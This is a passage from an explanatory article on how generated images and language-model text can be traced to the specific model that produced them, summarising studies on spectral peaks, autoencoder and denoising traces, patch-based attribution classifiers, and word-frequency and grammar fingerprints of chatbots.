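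The diffusion models therefore don't share one kind of mark. Corvi and colleagues also trained a detector only on Latent Diffusion images and tested it on resized and compressed images from other generators. The AUC was 1.00 for Stable Diffusion and 0.97 for both Taming Transformers and DALL·E Mini, but 0.82 for ADM and 0.74 for DALL·E 2. In this test, having a decoder similar to Latent Diffusion's mattered more than being a diffusion model. GLIDE doesn't fit this pattern, since it scored 0.96 without an autoencoder.

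In *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022) compared five GANs with five diffusion models, all trained on the same collection of bedroom photographs. They averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each model. The GANs' averaged spectra showed a regular grid, while those of four diffusion models showed almost none. The exception was Latent Diffusion, the only one of the five diffusion models with an autoencoder.

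Upsampling alone doesn't easily explain this, because the networks inside the other four diffusion models upsample too. Ricker and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may be responsible, since the GANs and Latent Diffusion's autoencoder were both trained to produce images that a second network would classify as real. The researchers didn't test this directly. Whatever the reason, upsampling seems to determine where peaks can occur without guaranteeing that they do.

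Later generators still leave spectral peaks in their images. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) found them in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3, with a different pattern for each. They then blanked out the peaks in images from eight generators and reran five detectors that had worked well. One lost about half its detections on average. The other four lost between none and about a quarter, so they must rely mostly on other traces.

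### The shared autoencoder

In most image generators that use an autoencoder, developers train the autoencoder first and freeze it while they train the rest of the model, as *DNA* explains. Several models can then share a decoder, as HiDream and the Flux models do.

The decoder can leave its mark even on a picture that no model generated. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) examines inpainting, in which a model regenerates one region of a picture but passes the whole picture through its autoencoder, slightly changing the background too. Encoding and decoding real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder, without any diffusion, reproduced 97.3% of this effect. The denoiser, the network that removes noise at each step, accounted for only another 1.6%. The mark in the background therefore identifies the autoencoder, and any model that uses the same autoencoder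 would leave it too.

### What denoising leaves behind

Diffusion models tend to produce too little very fine detail. Ricker and colleagues tracked this through ADM's thousand-step denoising process. The image's spectrum came closest to that of real photographs about ten steps before the end, while noise was still visible. The last steps then removed too much fine detail.

One explanation for the errors in fine detail is that training gives too little weight to the last few generation steps, where that detail forms and which are the hardest to get right. Training covers many noise levels, and developers choose how much the errors at each level count. They usually count all levels equally, which gives the last steps much less weight than a strict likelihood calculation would. This tends to make images look better but their finest detail less accurate. Generating with more steps reduced the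 shortfall, so this part of the mark can vary between two images from the same checkpoint.

Denoising also affects coarser structure. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) used a diffusion model to turn 1,000 real photographs partly into noise and then denoise them. When the photographs were turned only moderately far into noise, the copies looked almost identical to the originals, but a detector's score rose steadily the further the process went. The researchers then combined the coarse structure of one version with the fine detail of the other. The detector's score depended mostly on the coarse structure, and taking just the lowest frequencies from the real photograph could change the result from fake to real.

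The autoencoder can't account for much of the trace. The detector accepted 97.9% of real photographs as real, and still accepted 95.5% after they were passed through the autoencoder without denoising. The same kind of detector, trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, also recognised images from PixelDiT, a diffusion model without an autoencoder. Cozzolino and colleagues found that the denoised copies varied less than the originals, but they say the origin of the trace in the diffusion process is still unknown.

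One possible source of these marks is a diffusion model's noise schedule, which sets how much noise is present at each step. During training, even the noisiest images still contain a little of the original, but generation starts from pure noise. This mismatch pushes the output away from real images even if the denoiser is accurate. The attribution method in *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) is based on the idea that this leftover signal differs between generators. It encodes an image with Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder, adds small amounts of noise, and looks for generator-specific traces. Any traces it finds could have other causes, because two generators usually differ in more than their noise schedules.

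### Marks copied from the training images

Corvi and colleagues noticed in 2023 that ADM and Latent Diffusion left an unexpected grid in pictures of bedrooms. The training photographs were all JPEG files saved at the same quality setting. JPEG compresses an image in 8-by-8-pixel blocks, and both models had learned to reproduce the faint edges of the blocks. The same two architectures produced no grid when trained on ImageNet, where JPEG traces are barely visible.

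An examiner could easily misread this mark. It appeared in images from two unrelated generators, and it also appears in real photographs saved as JPEGs. It has the same spacing as the peaks from a decoder that upsamples by 8.

### Architecture or trained model?

The different parts of the mark come from different places, so they also narrow down the source to different degrees:

| Part of the mark | What determines it | What else may share it |
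| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible positions of peaks | upsampling factors | any model with the same total factor |
| Heights of peaks | learned weights, mostly the decoder's | models that reuse the decoder |
| Too little fine detail | training objective and number of steps | many diffusion models |
| Subtler traces of denoising | the denoiser's learned weights | copies of the same checkpoint |
| JPEG grid | training images | other models trained on them, and real JPEGs |

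This helps to reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Marra and colleagues found that GANs with the same architecture had clearly different fingerprints when trained on different images, while Afchar and colleagues found that retraining did not move the peaks. Both can be true because an averaged residual contains much more than the positions of peaks. In the earlier example, filter weights of 1 and 0.8 would produce a ripple at the same frequency as weights of 1 and 0.9, but twice as large. Two trained copies of one architecture can differ in this way at every peak. The GANs in the 2018 test were also trained on images of different subjects, which probably made their fingerprints differ more.

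Work on autoencoders shows how specific the learned part of the mark can be. *Déjà VAE* (2026) describes a program that passes an image through seven autoencoders and picks the one that changes it least. For three groups of images, it picked the right one 100%, 98.5% and 94.5% of the time, against a chance level of 14%. But it picked the SDXL autoencoder for only 7.0% of SDXL's images, apparently because they came from a different version of that autoencoder. The architecture therefore doesn't seem to determine the whole mark.

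When several models use the same decoder, only their denoisers can distinguish their images. *Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses* (2026) reports a test with eight models, five of which share Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Two methods that rely on the decoder identified the correct model for only 20% to 27% of the images from those five, about the rate expected from guessing among the five. A third method, which measures how each candidate's denoiser responds to the image, identified the correct model for 99.9% of the images from all eight. Although this method is white-box, its result shows that a denoiser's learned weights leave enough information in an image to identify the model, even after a shared decoder has turned the denoiser's output into pixels.

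## How precisely can an image be assigned to its generator?

A trained classifier can often identify the exact model that made an image if its training data included images from that model. In the best test so far, a small neural network chose correctly among 25 image generators 98.9% of the time, using only the image. It does much worse with generators it wasn't trained on. In one test, it wrongly attributed 97% of DALL·E 3's images to generators from its training data.

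### Separating copies of the same network

Marra and colleagues found GAN fingerprints by averaging residuals. In the same year, Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, let a neural network find them instead. They trained a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across a picture, to predict each image's source. Every source supplied 100,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, all 128 pixels square, and real photographs counted as one of the sources. Yu and colleagues then varied one property of the GANs at a time:

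| What differed between the GANs | Accuracy on faces | Accuracy on bedrooms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture (four designs) | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Training photographs (one design, ProGAN) | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Random seed (ten copies of ProGAN) | 99.1% | 97.0% |

Chance accuracy is 20% in the first row and 9% in the last. The ten copies in the last row had the same architecture and training photographs but different seeds, which set the networks' random starting weights.

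In the second row, each of ten training sets differed from a base set of 100,000 photographs by a different number of images, from one to all 100,000. Accuracy did not depend on how much the sets overlapped. Changing a single photograph alters one step of training, so every later step starts from slightly different weights and the two networks finish with different weights. When Yu and colleagues trained two copies with the same seed and the same data, the classifier could not tell them apart, which rules out some accidental difference in how they had prepared each source's images as the explanation for its accuracy.

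A GAN's fingerprint can be specific to one set of trained weights. Visible mistakes don't explain the fingerprint, since attribution was just as accurate on the 10% of images that most resembled real photographs.

### Classifying an image patch by patch

Yu and colleagues worked with small GAN pictures of one subject at a time. Livne and colleagues applied the same basic idea to current text-to-image generators. Their method, Raw-Patch Attribution (RPA), has four steps:

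1. Cut the image into patches of 64 by 64 pixels. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 gives 256 patches. If the sides aren't multiples of 64, the patches at the edge overlap.
2. Run each patch through a small convolutional network, which gives one score for each candidate generator.
3. Average each generator's scores over all patches, giving overlapping patches less weight.
4. Name the generator with the highest average.

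In symbols, the answer is the generator k that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ fₖ(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is a patch, fₖ(pᵢ) is its score for generator k and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose there are two candidates and three patches:

| Patch | Score for Flux | Score for SDXL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sky | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Fur | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Leaves | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The sky patch alone would narrowly give the wrong answer, but the other two patches outweigh it. On real images, a single patch covering only 0.4% of a full-size picture gave 91.9% accuracy among 25 generators. Four patches gave 97.6%, and using more than 64 brought negligible gains.

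Livne and colleagues tested RPA on two image collections. *DRAGON*, by Bertazzini, Shullani and colleagues (2025), provides images from 25 openly available diffusion models, including SDXL and six of its derivatives. *OpenFake*, by Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025), covers 27 open and commercial generators in the version Livne and colleagues used. On each collection, they trained RPA on 750 images per generator and compared it with four earlier methods. Of these, DE-FAKE needs the prompt as well as the image. USIA trains a classifier on features from CLIP, the image-and-caption network, and OCC-CLIP uses a separate detector for each candidate generator. LIDA, from *Attribution as Retrieval* by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), searches a register of examples for the most similar image.

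| Method | DRAGON (chance 4.0%) | OpenFake (chance 3.7%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RPA | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| DE-FAKE | 62.0% | 57.3% |
| USIA | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| LIDA | 24.0% | 17.7% |
| OCC-CLIP | 8.6% | 15.8% |

RPA also beat AEDR, the white-box method that uses the candidates' own autoencoders. On eight models compared two at a time, AEDR averaged 95.1% and RPA 99.5%. RPA still got 98.8% when choosing among all eight at once.

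About 85% of RPA's errors on both collections were mix-ups between models in the same family or between early versions of Stable Diffusion. Bertazzini and colleagues had seen the same tendency in DE-FAKE, whose accuracy ranged from 88% for the easiest model to 16% for SDXL. It often attributed SDXL's images to distilled or fine-tuned versions of SDXL. These derivatives were easier to recognise than the original, perhaps because each adds a trait of its own to those it shares with SDXL.

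RPA doesn't need much training data. Cutting the training set from 750 images per generator to 75 lowered its accuracy on DRAGON by 2.5 percentage points, and even with eight images per generator, its accuracy was 16 times higher than chance.

### Where the signal is

Most networks for analysing pictures are trained to recognise what a picture shows, and this makes them a poor starting point for identifying its generator. When Livne and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of such networks instead of raw pixels, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 55.6% with CLIP and 44.9% with DINOv3, another general-purpose vision network. Networks like CLIP learn to ignore small variations in texture, and those variations seem to identify the generator.

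Tests with different patch sizes also suggest that the evidence is in local detail. On the 20 DRAGON models that produce 1,024 by 1,024 images, a classifier that took in the whole picture at once scored 51.7%. With 64-pixel patches it scored 98.6%, and with 16-pixel patches 96.3%. Part of the gain may come from having more training examples, because each picture provides 256 patches instead of one. But if the evidence lay in composition or the shapes of objects, cutting up the pictures should have lowered the score.

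Livne and colleagues then tested the network on images with part of the spectrum removed. It was right 46.1% of the time without the lower half of the frequencies, which holds most of the visible content, and 13.8% of the time without the upper half, which holds the fine detail.

Those tests show which parts of an image the network depends on. A transplant experiment shows that fine detail alone can change its answer. Livne and colleagues took the coarse part of one image, the host, and added the fine detail of a generated image, the donor:

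new image = low(host) + α × high(donor)

The hosts were real photographs, images from other generators and plain grey fields, and α sets the strength of the transplant. As α increased, the network attributed the image to the donor's generator more often, whatever the host. The effect was weaker but still present after the researchers cut the donor's fine detail into 8-pixel blocks and shuffled them, which destroys any recognisable object. The grey field is the most convincing case because it has no subject matter. In the example they show in full, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the donor, a faint transplant led the network to pick PixArt-Σ, which had nothing to do with the image, because a closed-set classifier must always pick one of the generators on its list.

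The fingerprint is also present in coarser detail. Yu and colleagues shrank their face images to 8 by 8 pixels, and a classifier trained on these still separated the copies of ProGAN with 67.4% accuracy. When they kept only the fine detail at that resolution, accuracy was 78.7%. For full-resolution faces, patches of 24 by 24 pixels worked as well as the whole image, while bedrooms needed patches about twice as wide.

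### Relatives and strangers

RPA was trained without information about which generators were related, but its internal features reflect those relationships. The network represents each image as 1,024 numbers just before computing its final scores. Livne and colleagues averaged these numbers for each of the 27 OpenFake generators, then repeatedly joined the most similar groups to form a tree. In addition to the Flux group that includes HiDream, the tree put the five SDXL variants together. It placed Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a new architecture and autoencoder, away from the older Stable Diffusion models. When the researchers rebuilt the tree 1,000 times from random resamples of the test images, 21 of its 26 internal branches appeared at least 95% of the time.

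This fits the earlier finding that models with a shared decoder share part of their mark. It also makes some generators hard to recognise as new. In the open-set test, Livne and colleagues trained the network on 17 of the OpenFake generators and held out the other ten, repeating this with five random splits. The network rejected an image as "unknown" if its confidence in the best candidate fell below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 95% of images from known generators would pass. The share of unknown images it caught varied enormously:

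| Held-out generator | Images correctly rejected |
| --- | --- |
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 84% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| SDXL | 41% |
| Juggernaut XL | 18% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

Each figure comes from only one to three of the splits, so small differences mean little. Juggernaut XL, a fine-tuned SDXL, scores low because the network confidently assigns its images to a known generator from the same family. Something similar may have happened with Midjourney 6, which was held out while Midjourney 7 was among the known generators.

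DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 are more worrying, because neither has a known relative among the 27, yet the network attributed their images to the wrong generators with high confidence. The images still seem to carry a trace of their source. When Livne and colleagues grouped unlabeled images from unknown generators by the network's internal features, DALL·E 3's images formed a clean group of their own. The features could distinguish DALL·E 3 from the other generators, but the confidence score did not indicate that the source was new.

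Adding new generators takes fairly little retraining. Livne and colleagues kept the 17-generator network fixed and retrained only its last layer to cover all 27. It then identified the ten new generators 85.1% of the time, while accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. A network trained on DRAGON and adapted to OpenFake in the same way reached 86.8%, with most of the loss among fine-tuned versions of Flux and SDXL. DRAGON has only one Flux model, so the network's original training did not cover differences within that family.

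### Compression, blur and resizing

Fine texture is also the part of a picture that ordinary processing damages most. Yu and colleagues tested their face classifier on damaged images, then trained it further on images with the same kind of damage:

| Damage | Before further training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 8.8% | 88.0% |
| Added noise | 9.1% | 93.0% |
| Blur | 49.6% | 97.2% |
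| Cropping | 46.8% | 98.3% |
| Random combinations | 19.3% | 72.6% |

With 11 sources, the first two results are no better than guessing. But the recovery shows that part of the fingerprint survived JPEG compression and noise, and that the classifier had learned to rely on the most fragile part.

Livne and colleagues trained a second version of RPA, adding compressed, blurred and resized copies to its training images. Its accuracy on clean DRAGON images was 98.0%, compared with 98.9% for the original. Accuracy declined gradually under compression, blur, resizing and cropping, and was lowest under heavy blur.

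The second version relies on a different part of the spectrum. It was still right 83.3% of the time when the researchers removed the upper half of the frequencies, compared with 13.8% for the original. It still doesn't seem to use the subject of the picture. Both versions stayed well above chance when the researchers cut each patch into 16-pixel blocks and shuffled them, leaving no recognisable structure. The generators apparently leave traces at several scales, and the training images determine which ones a classifier learns.

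This doesn't settle how well RPA would work on pictures from social media. Livne and colleagues applied only one kind of damage to each image, but a shared picture may have been cropped, resized and repeatedly compressed. In Yu and colleagues' tests, combinations of damage were the hardest case even after further training. Neither study tested attempts to remove an image's fingerprint by someone who can see the classifier's response.

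### Attribution from a few examples

RPA needs training images from every generator it can identify. LIDA is designed to work with ten or fewer images per generator, which it stores in a register. It compares each new image with those in the register and assigns it the label of the closest match.

LIDA first removes most of the scene from an image but preserves patterns in the faint noise. A computer stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, written with eight binary digits. LIDA keeps only the last three digits, then sets the value to 0 if all three are 0 and to 255 otherwise. For example, 200 is 11001000 in binary and becomes 0, while 201 is 11001001 and becomes 255. The result is a speckled image that shows which colour values were exact multiples of 8.

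Wang and colleagues trained the network on real photographs in this form, then adjusted it using the examples in the register. With ten examples per source, LIDA was right 54.0% of the time on GenImage, a collection of real photographs and images from eight generators, where chance is 11.1%. RPA's features with a newly trained last layer got about 72% under the same protocol. LIDA did far better with broad groups, getting 88.7% when it only had to separate real photographs, GAN images, Midjourney images and other diffusion images.

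### Verifying a generator nobody trained on

Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) went further in *One for All* and trained without any generated images. They built an autoencoder that randomly changes its decoder each time it rebuilds a photograph, varying the choice, number and order of upsampling methods, activation functions and normalisation steps. There are about 1.6 trillion possible combinations, and each should leave a slightly different mark on the image.

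A second network takes the spectra of the rebuilt photographs' residuals as input. It learns to produce similar representations for images from the same version of the decoder and different ones for images from different versions. The same picture can go through several decoders during training, so the network can't use the picture's subject to tell the decoders apart.

The system can compare a disputed image with 100 images from a suspected generator and estimate whether they have the same source, even if the generator didn't exist when the system was trained. Fei and colleagues measured the AUC for telling each generator's images from those of each other generator, where guessing gives 50%. It averaged 94.1% on one collection and 83.1% on another with more recent models. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the AUC averaged 76.4% but varied widely depending on the other generator, probably because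 some, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, are closely related to it.

With an added classifier, the same features also worked well for detecting an unfamiliar copy of a known architecture. Fei and colleagues tested this with GANs that differed from the known ones only in their random seed, and got an AUC of 98.4%. Nine earlier methods scored between 53% and 69%. The classifier of Yu and colleagues was at the bottom of that range, although it had separated different seeds almost perfectly when it was trained on all of them. Training a network to distinguish ten known copies evidently doesn't enable it to detect an eleventh. The method of Fei and colleagues had no advantage on new architectures, where it scored 83% and the best earlier method 84%.

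### Measuring the distance from real images

Both of those methods learn the fingerprint from examples without first defining it. *ManiFPT* instead defines the fingerprint as the difference between a generated image and the nearest point on the surface formed by real images. Song and Itti (2025) keep that definition in *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models* but change how they find the nearest point.

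*ManiFPT* measures distance in a straight line, which is a problem because the surface is curved. Averaging two photographs of different faces pixel by pixel, for example, produces a double exposure, which lies off the surface because it isn't a realistic face. Song and Itti train an autoencoder on real images and measure the distance between two points by how much the decoded picture changes along a path between them. They find several real images near the generated one, compute their average along the curved surface, and subtract it from the generated image. A classifier then predicts the source from the difference.

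Song and Itti tested this on four collections. Within each, all the generators had trained on the same photographs, so the classifier couldn't tell them apart by differences in training subjects. Accuracy ranged from 65.8% to 78.2%, which was 2 to 8 percentage points higher than *ManiFPT*'s. Chance was 11% or less. They also trained the classifier on generators of small pictures of objects and animals, then tested it on generators of faces. It was right 67.8% of the time, compared with 74.7% when it had trained on the face generators. This suggests that an architecture leaves some of the same traces in its images regardless of the subjects it was trained on.

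The definition is hard to apply to most commercial generators because it refers to the real images a generator trained on, which nobody outside the company has.

### Why the same method gets different scores

LIDA's accuracy was 54.0% with nine candidate sources in its own paper and 24.0% with 25 on DRAGON. The longer list of candidates is only part of the reason for the drop. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, LIDA still falls from 0.48 to 0.21.

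The choice of candidates probably matters more. LIDA's average on GenImage includes 98.5% for BigGAN, the only GAN, and 83.4% for real photographs. It averaged 29% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the similar model Wukong. DRAGON has no GANs, and many of its models are closely related. In another test, Wang and colleagues merged DALL·E, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney into one category because their noise patterns looked too similar, whereas DRAGON requires telling such similar models apart.

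The two tests also used LIDA differently. Wang and colleagues adjusted the network to the examples in the register. Livne and colleagues list LIDA among the methods that reuse a fixed representation, and they used DRAGON's whole training set as the register. Their result therefore may not show how well LIDA would perform on DRAGON after adjustment. RPA still looks like the better method because it also outperformed LIDA under LIDA's own protocol, though by 18 points rather than the 75 on DRAGON.

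The accuracy of Yu and colleagues' classifier fell similarly. Song and Itti retrained it on their four collections and got 61% to 62%. *Causal Fingerprints of AI Generative Models* (2025) reports 64.4% in a test with only four generators, two GANs and two diffusion models, which should be easier to tell apart than ten copies of ProGAN. But that test had much more varied subjects and only 10,000 images per generator, compared with more than 100,000 in the original.

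Even the ranking of methods can change from one test to another. An older method based on colour statistics trailed Song and Itti's by 8 to 38 points on their collections, but beat it by almost 10 points in the four-generator test. In each paper, the method it introduced came first. A headline figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the candidates, the amount of training data and who ran the comparison.

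### The generator or the circumstances?

A classifier may learn differences between its training images that have nothing to do with the generator. File format is the best-documented example. DRAGON stores its generated images as PNGs, which lose no detail, and its real photographs as JPEGs. Bertazzini and colleagues ran DIRE, a detector of diffusion images, on both and got an accuracy of 92%. When they saved the generated images as high-quality JPEGs too, accuracy fell to 83%, so some of DIRE's original accuracy came from recognising JPEGs. File format can't explain RPA's result on DRAGON, because all 25 sources are PNGs, but it would become a problem again if someone added real photographs as another source without converting the files.

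Image size is another clue to the generator. Most DRAGON models produce images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but two produce 768 by 768 and three produce 512 by 512. RPA is not given the image size, but each patch of a smaller image covers more of the scene. Testing only the 20 models with the same image size removes this clue, and accuracy in that test was 98.6%.

An image's subject can mislead even a powerful network such as CLIP. Fei and colleagues compared two versions of StyleGAN, each trained once on human faces and once on animals, for a total of four GANs. CLIP separated StyleGAN2's animals from StyleGAN2's faces perfectly, with an AUC of 100%. When both GANs made faces, its AUC was as low as 30.5%, worse than guessing, while Fei and colleagues' method got 91.1% on the same comparison. Their method depended somewhat on architecture, averaging 95% when the two GANs had different architectures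 and 82% when only their training pictures differed.

DRAGON's shared prompts control for subject matter. Bertazzini and colleagues created them by having a language model expand 1,000 category names, such as kinds of animals and objects, into detailed descriptions. OpenFake is less controlled. Livne and colleagues describe its images as collected in the wild, with varied prompts and sizes and unknown settings. These incidental differences could account for some of the 95.0% on OpenFake, but probably not much, because a network trained on OpenFake also reached 96.6% on DRAGON after Livne and colleagues retrained only its last layer. Features that mainly captured the subjects most common in OpenFake would have been of little use on DRAGON.

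The main gap in the evidence concerns generation settings. Bertazzini and colleagues used each model's default settings, so all of a generator's images in DRAGON share one number of denoising steps and one image size. SDXL Turbo is a distilled model that runs in fewer steps than SDXL. A classifier could separate the two by traces of the shorter process, then fail when someone runs either model with unusual settings. Yu and colleagues showed that differences in weights are enough to separate GANs, but GANs have no denoising steps to vary. An equivalent test for diffusion models would involve training a classifier on images from each checkpoint at some settings and testing it on images made at others. Livne and colleagues leave this test to future work.

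## What distinguishes one language model's writing from another's?

Language models differ mostly in how often they use ordinary words, phrases and formatting. A classifier can learn these differences from sample texts, and one correctly identified which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1% of the time. Two sizes of the same model are much harder to tell apart. Models trained on identical data are harder still, which suggests that most of a model's style comes from its data.

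### How small differences add up

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it samples one. Several tokens often fit, and models can differ in how likely they make each one. One model might introduce a list of examples with "such as" 70% of the time and another 50%. A single "such as" is weak evidence of the source, but a page of text contains hundreds of choices like this, which together can be stronger evidence.

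Suppose two models use a few words at the following (invented) rates, and we have a 500-word passage from one of them:

| Word | Model A, per 1,000 words | Model B, per 1,000 words | A's rate divided by B's | Uses in the passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 60 | 45 | 1.33 | 30 |
| and | 36 | 30 | 1.20 | 18 |
| overall | 2 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 1 |
| all other words | 902 | 924.5 | 0.976 | 451 |

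Every "the" favours A a little. Every word in the last row favours B very slightly, because B uses the first three less and so has more room for the rest. If we treat each word as a separate draw, we can multiply the ratios, once for each use:

(60/45)³⁰ × (36/30)¹⁸ × (2/0.5) × (902/924.5)⁴⁵¹ ≈ 9

The passage is about nine times as probable under A as under B. A passage four times as long with the same proportions is about 6,300 times as probable. These figures overstate the evidence, because words in real text aren't independent of one another, since the topic and the neighbouring words affect them all. But the example shows why a longer passage helps so much. A word that both models use equally often has a ratio of 1, so it makes no difference, however common it is.

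The average evidence per word, when A is the true source, is

D(A‖B) = Σ p_A(w) ln(p_A(w) / p_B(w))

where p_A(w) is the share of A's words that are w. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only if the two models use every word equally often, and here it is about 0.0044. That is tiny, but it is multiplied by the number of words.

### Telling five chatbots apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. The classifier was a fine-tuned version of LLM2vec, a language model adapted to turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. It identified the correct chatbot for 97.1% of the test responses, where chance is 20%. Classifiers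 trained on just two of the chatbots were right at least 97.2% of the time. In a second test, with small open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, accuracy was 96.3%, where chance is 25%.

Generation settings remain an open question for images but seem to matter less for text. Sun and colleagues had one Llama model write with four methods of picking the next token, then trained classifiers to tell the methods apart. The best accuracy for any pair of methods was 59.6%, compared with 50% by chance. For five temperatures (a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens), accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 20% by chance. If the settings had a large effect on style, the classifiers should have separated these texts easily.

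To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the chatbots' responses in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version:

| Version of the responses | Accuracy (chance 20%) |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
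| Paraphrased by another language model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

The third row is the most informative because putting a text's words in random order removes its grammar and argument. Only the word counts remain, and they were nearly enough to identify the model. A much simpler classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs got 85.5%. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) reports 98.7% for a classifier based on word frequencies, with seven candidate models and unedited passages.

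Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other chatbots. ChatGPT often wrote "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude wrote "according to" and "based on". The opening of a response is especially distinctive, and a classifier that saw only the first token identified the chatbot correctly about half the time. ChatGPT tended to bold key points and add headings, while many of Claude's responses had neither.

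When Sun and colleagues asked the four small open models for plain text, the accuracy of identifying which model wrote a response fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. When they instead asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, it fell to 93.0%.

Sun and colleagues take the results for paraphrased and translated text as evidence that the models also differ in meaning, or what they tend to say. That is plausible, since ChatGPT gave long explanations where Claude kept to the main points. But a paraphrase or translation also keeps the order of the points and roughly the length of the response, so these tests don't isolate meaning. Summaries come closer to isolating it, and the classifiers were much less accurate on them. Each classifier was also trained on rewritten text, so although the results show that evidence of the source survives rewriting, a classifier trained only on ordinary responses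 could still miss it.

### Grammar and model families

*Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2025) examined grammar as well as words, by counting short runs of words, characters and parts of speech, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun. A classifier made of many small decision trees used these counts to identify a text's source. In one test, the possible sources were a human, ChatGPT and Google's older Flan-T5 model, and the classifier's average F1 score was 0.94. With Claude in place of Flan-T5, the score was 0.91.

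Parts of speech are useful because they carry little information about a text's topic. McGovern and colleagues used one kind of count at a time to separate the model GPT-J from human writers. Counts of part-of-speech sequences gave an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for word sequences. They suggest that topic affects the word sequences too much.

They also compared models of different sizes, measuring how much the part-of-speech frequencies in each model's text differed from those in human text (0 means identical). The LLaMA models with 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters scored 0.056, 0.055 and 0.053. Meta's OPT models varied much more, from 0.048 to 0.162.

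The similar LLaMA scores are weaker evidence than they look, because two models can differ from human writing by the same amount but in different ways. GLM-130B, from another developer, also scored 0.055. A better test is whether a detector trained on one model's text recognises text from related models. McGovern and colleagues trained detectors on seven randomly chosen models. The share of machine-written texts that the detectors caught fell by 0.01 on average when the text came from another model in the same family, and by 0.62 when it came from other families.

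So models in the same family share a trace, at least among these older ones. Models of different sizes may still differ in smaller ways that a detector doesn't need to learn.

### Writing without a topic

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, tested what models write when a prompt gives them almost no information. They used 36 openings such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", and some that were only punctuation. They also left out the chat template, the hidden markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Without it, a model continues the text instead of asking what the user wants. Sixteen open models from four families wrote 16,000 texts each.

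The model families wrote about different things. Over half of the texts by OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were about programming or mathematics. Llama wrote more literature than the others, DeepSeek wrote more about religion, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice questions.

Kwon and Zou then converted each text into an embedding and trained a simple classifier to identify the model that wrote it. The classifier identified the right family for 80.4% of texts. Always guessing the larger of the Llama and Qwen families would be right at least 37.5% of the time, because those two families include twelve of the sixteen models. The classifier identified the right model for 49.6% of texts, compared with about 6% by chance.

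The classifier identifies the right model family for 80.4% of texts and the exact model for 49.6%. For the roughly 31% of texts that make up the difference, it picks the wrong model from the right family. Most of its errors are between models that differ only in size.

This makes sense if the classifier mainly recognises topics. The two GPT-OSS models scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 means an identical mix of topics. An algorithms puzzle is therefore good evidence for GPT-OSS but almost no help in telling which of the two models wrote it. The classifier may also have missed finer habits, because Kwon and Zou did not adapt the embeddings to the task.

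A better classifier probably wouldn't close the gap, though. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on four sizes of Qwen2.5 and got 59.8% accuracy, where chance is 25%. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions were the hardest pair to tell apart, at 63.1%, where chance is 50%. *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of language models' influence on academic papers, reports that accuracy also fell as the number of candidate categories grew.

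I don't expect the topic part of this trace to help much with ordinary text, because the user normally chooses the subject. For example, GPT-OSS almost never wrote about law unprompted, but it can answer legal questions well.

### Where the differences come from

The last stages of training, which turn a model that continues text into a chatbot, have a large effect on how distinctive its writing is. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 87.3% of the time on the four small open models before those stages and 96.3% after them, although the prompts also differed. They then fine-tuned the untuned versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, which removed most of what had distinguished the two models. A classifier could tell them apart 96.5% of the time before this fine-tuning but only 59.8% after it, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

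Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, asked what differences remain between models' writing when the training data is identical from the start. They first tested six public models with about 7 billion parameters each, all trained on different data. Then they trained their own, smaller models on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, changing one thing at a time. Each model continued the opening 50 characters of many web pages. One classifier used only how often each token occurred, and another, a fine-tuned neural network, also used the order of the text.

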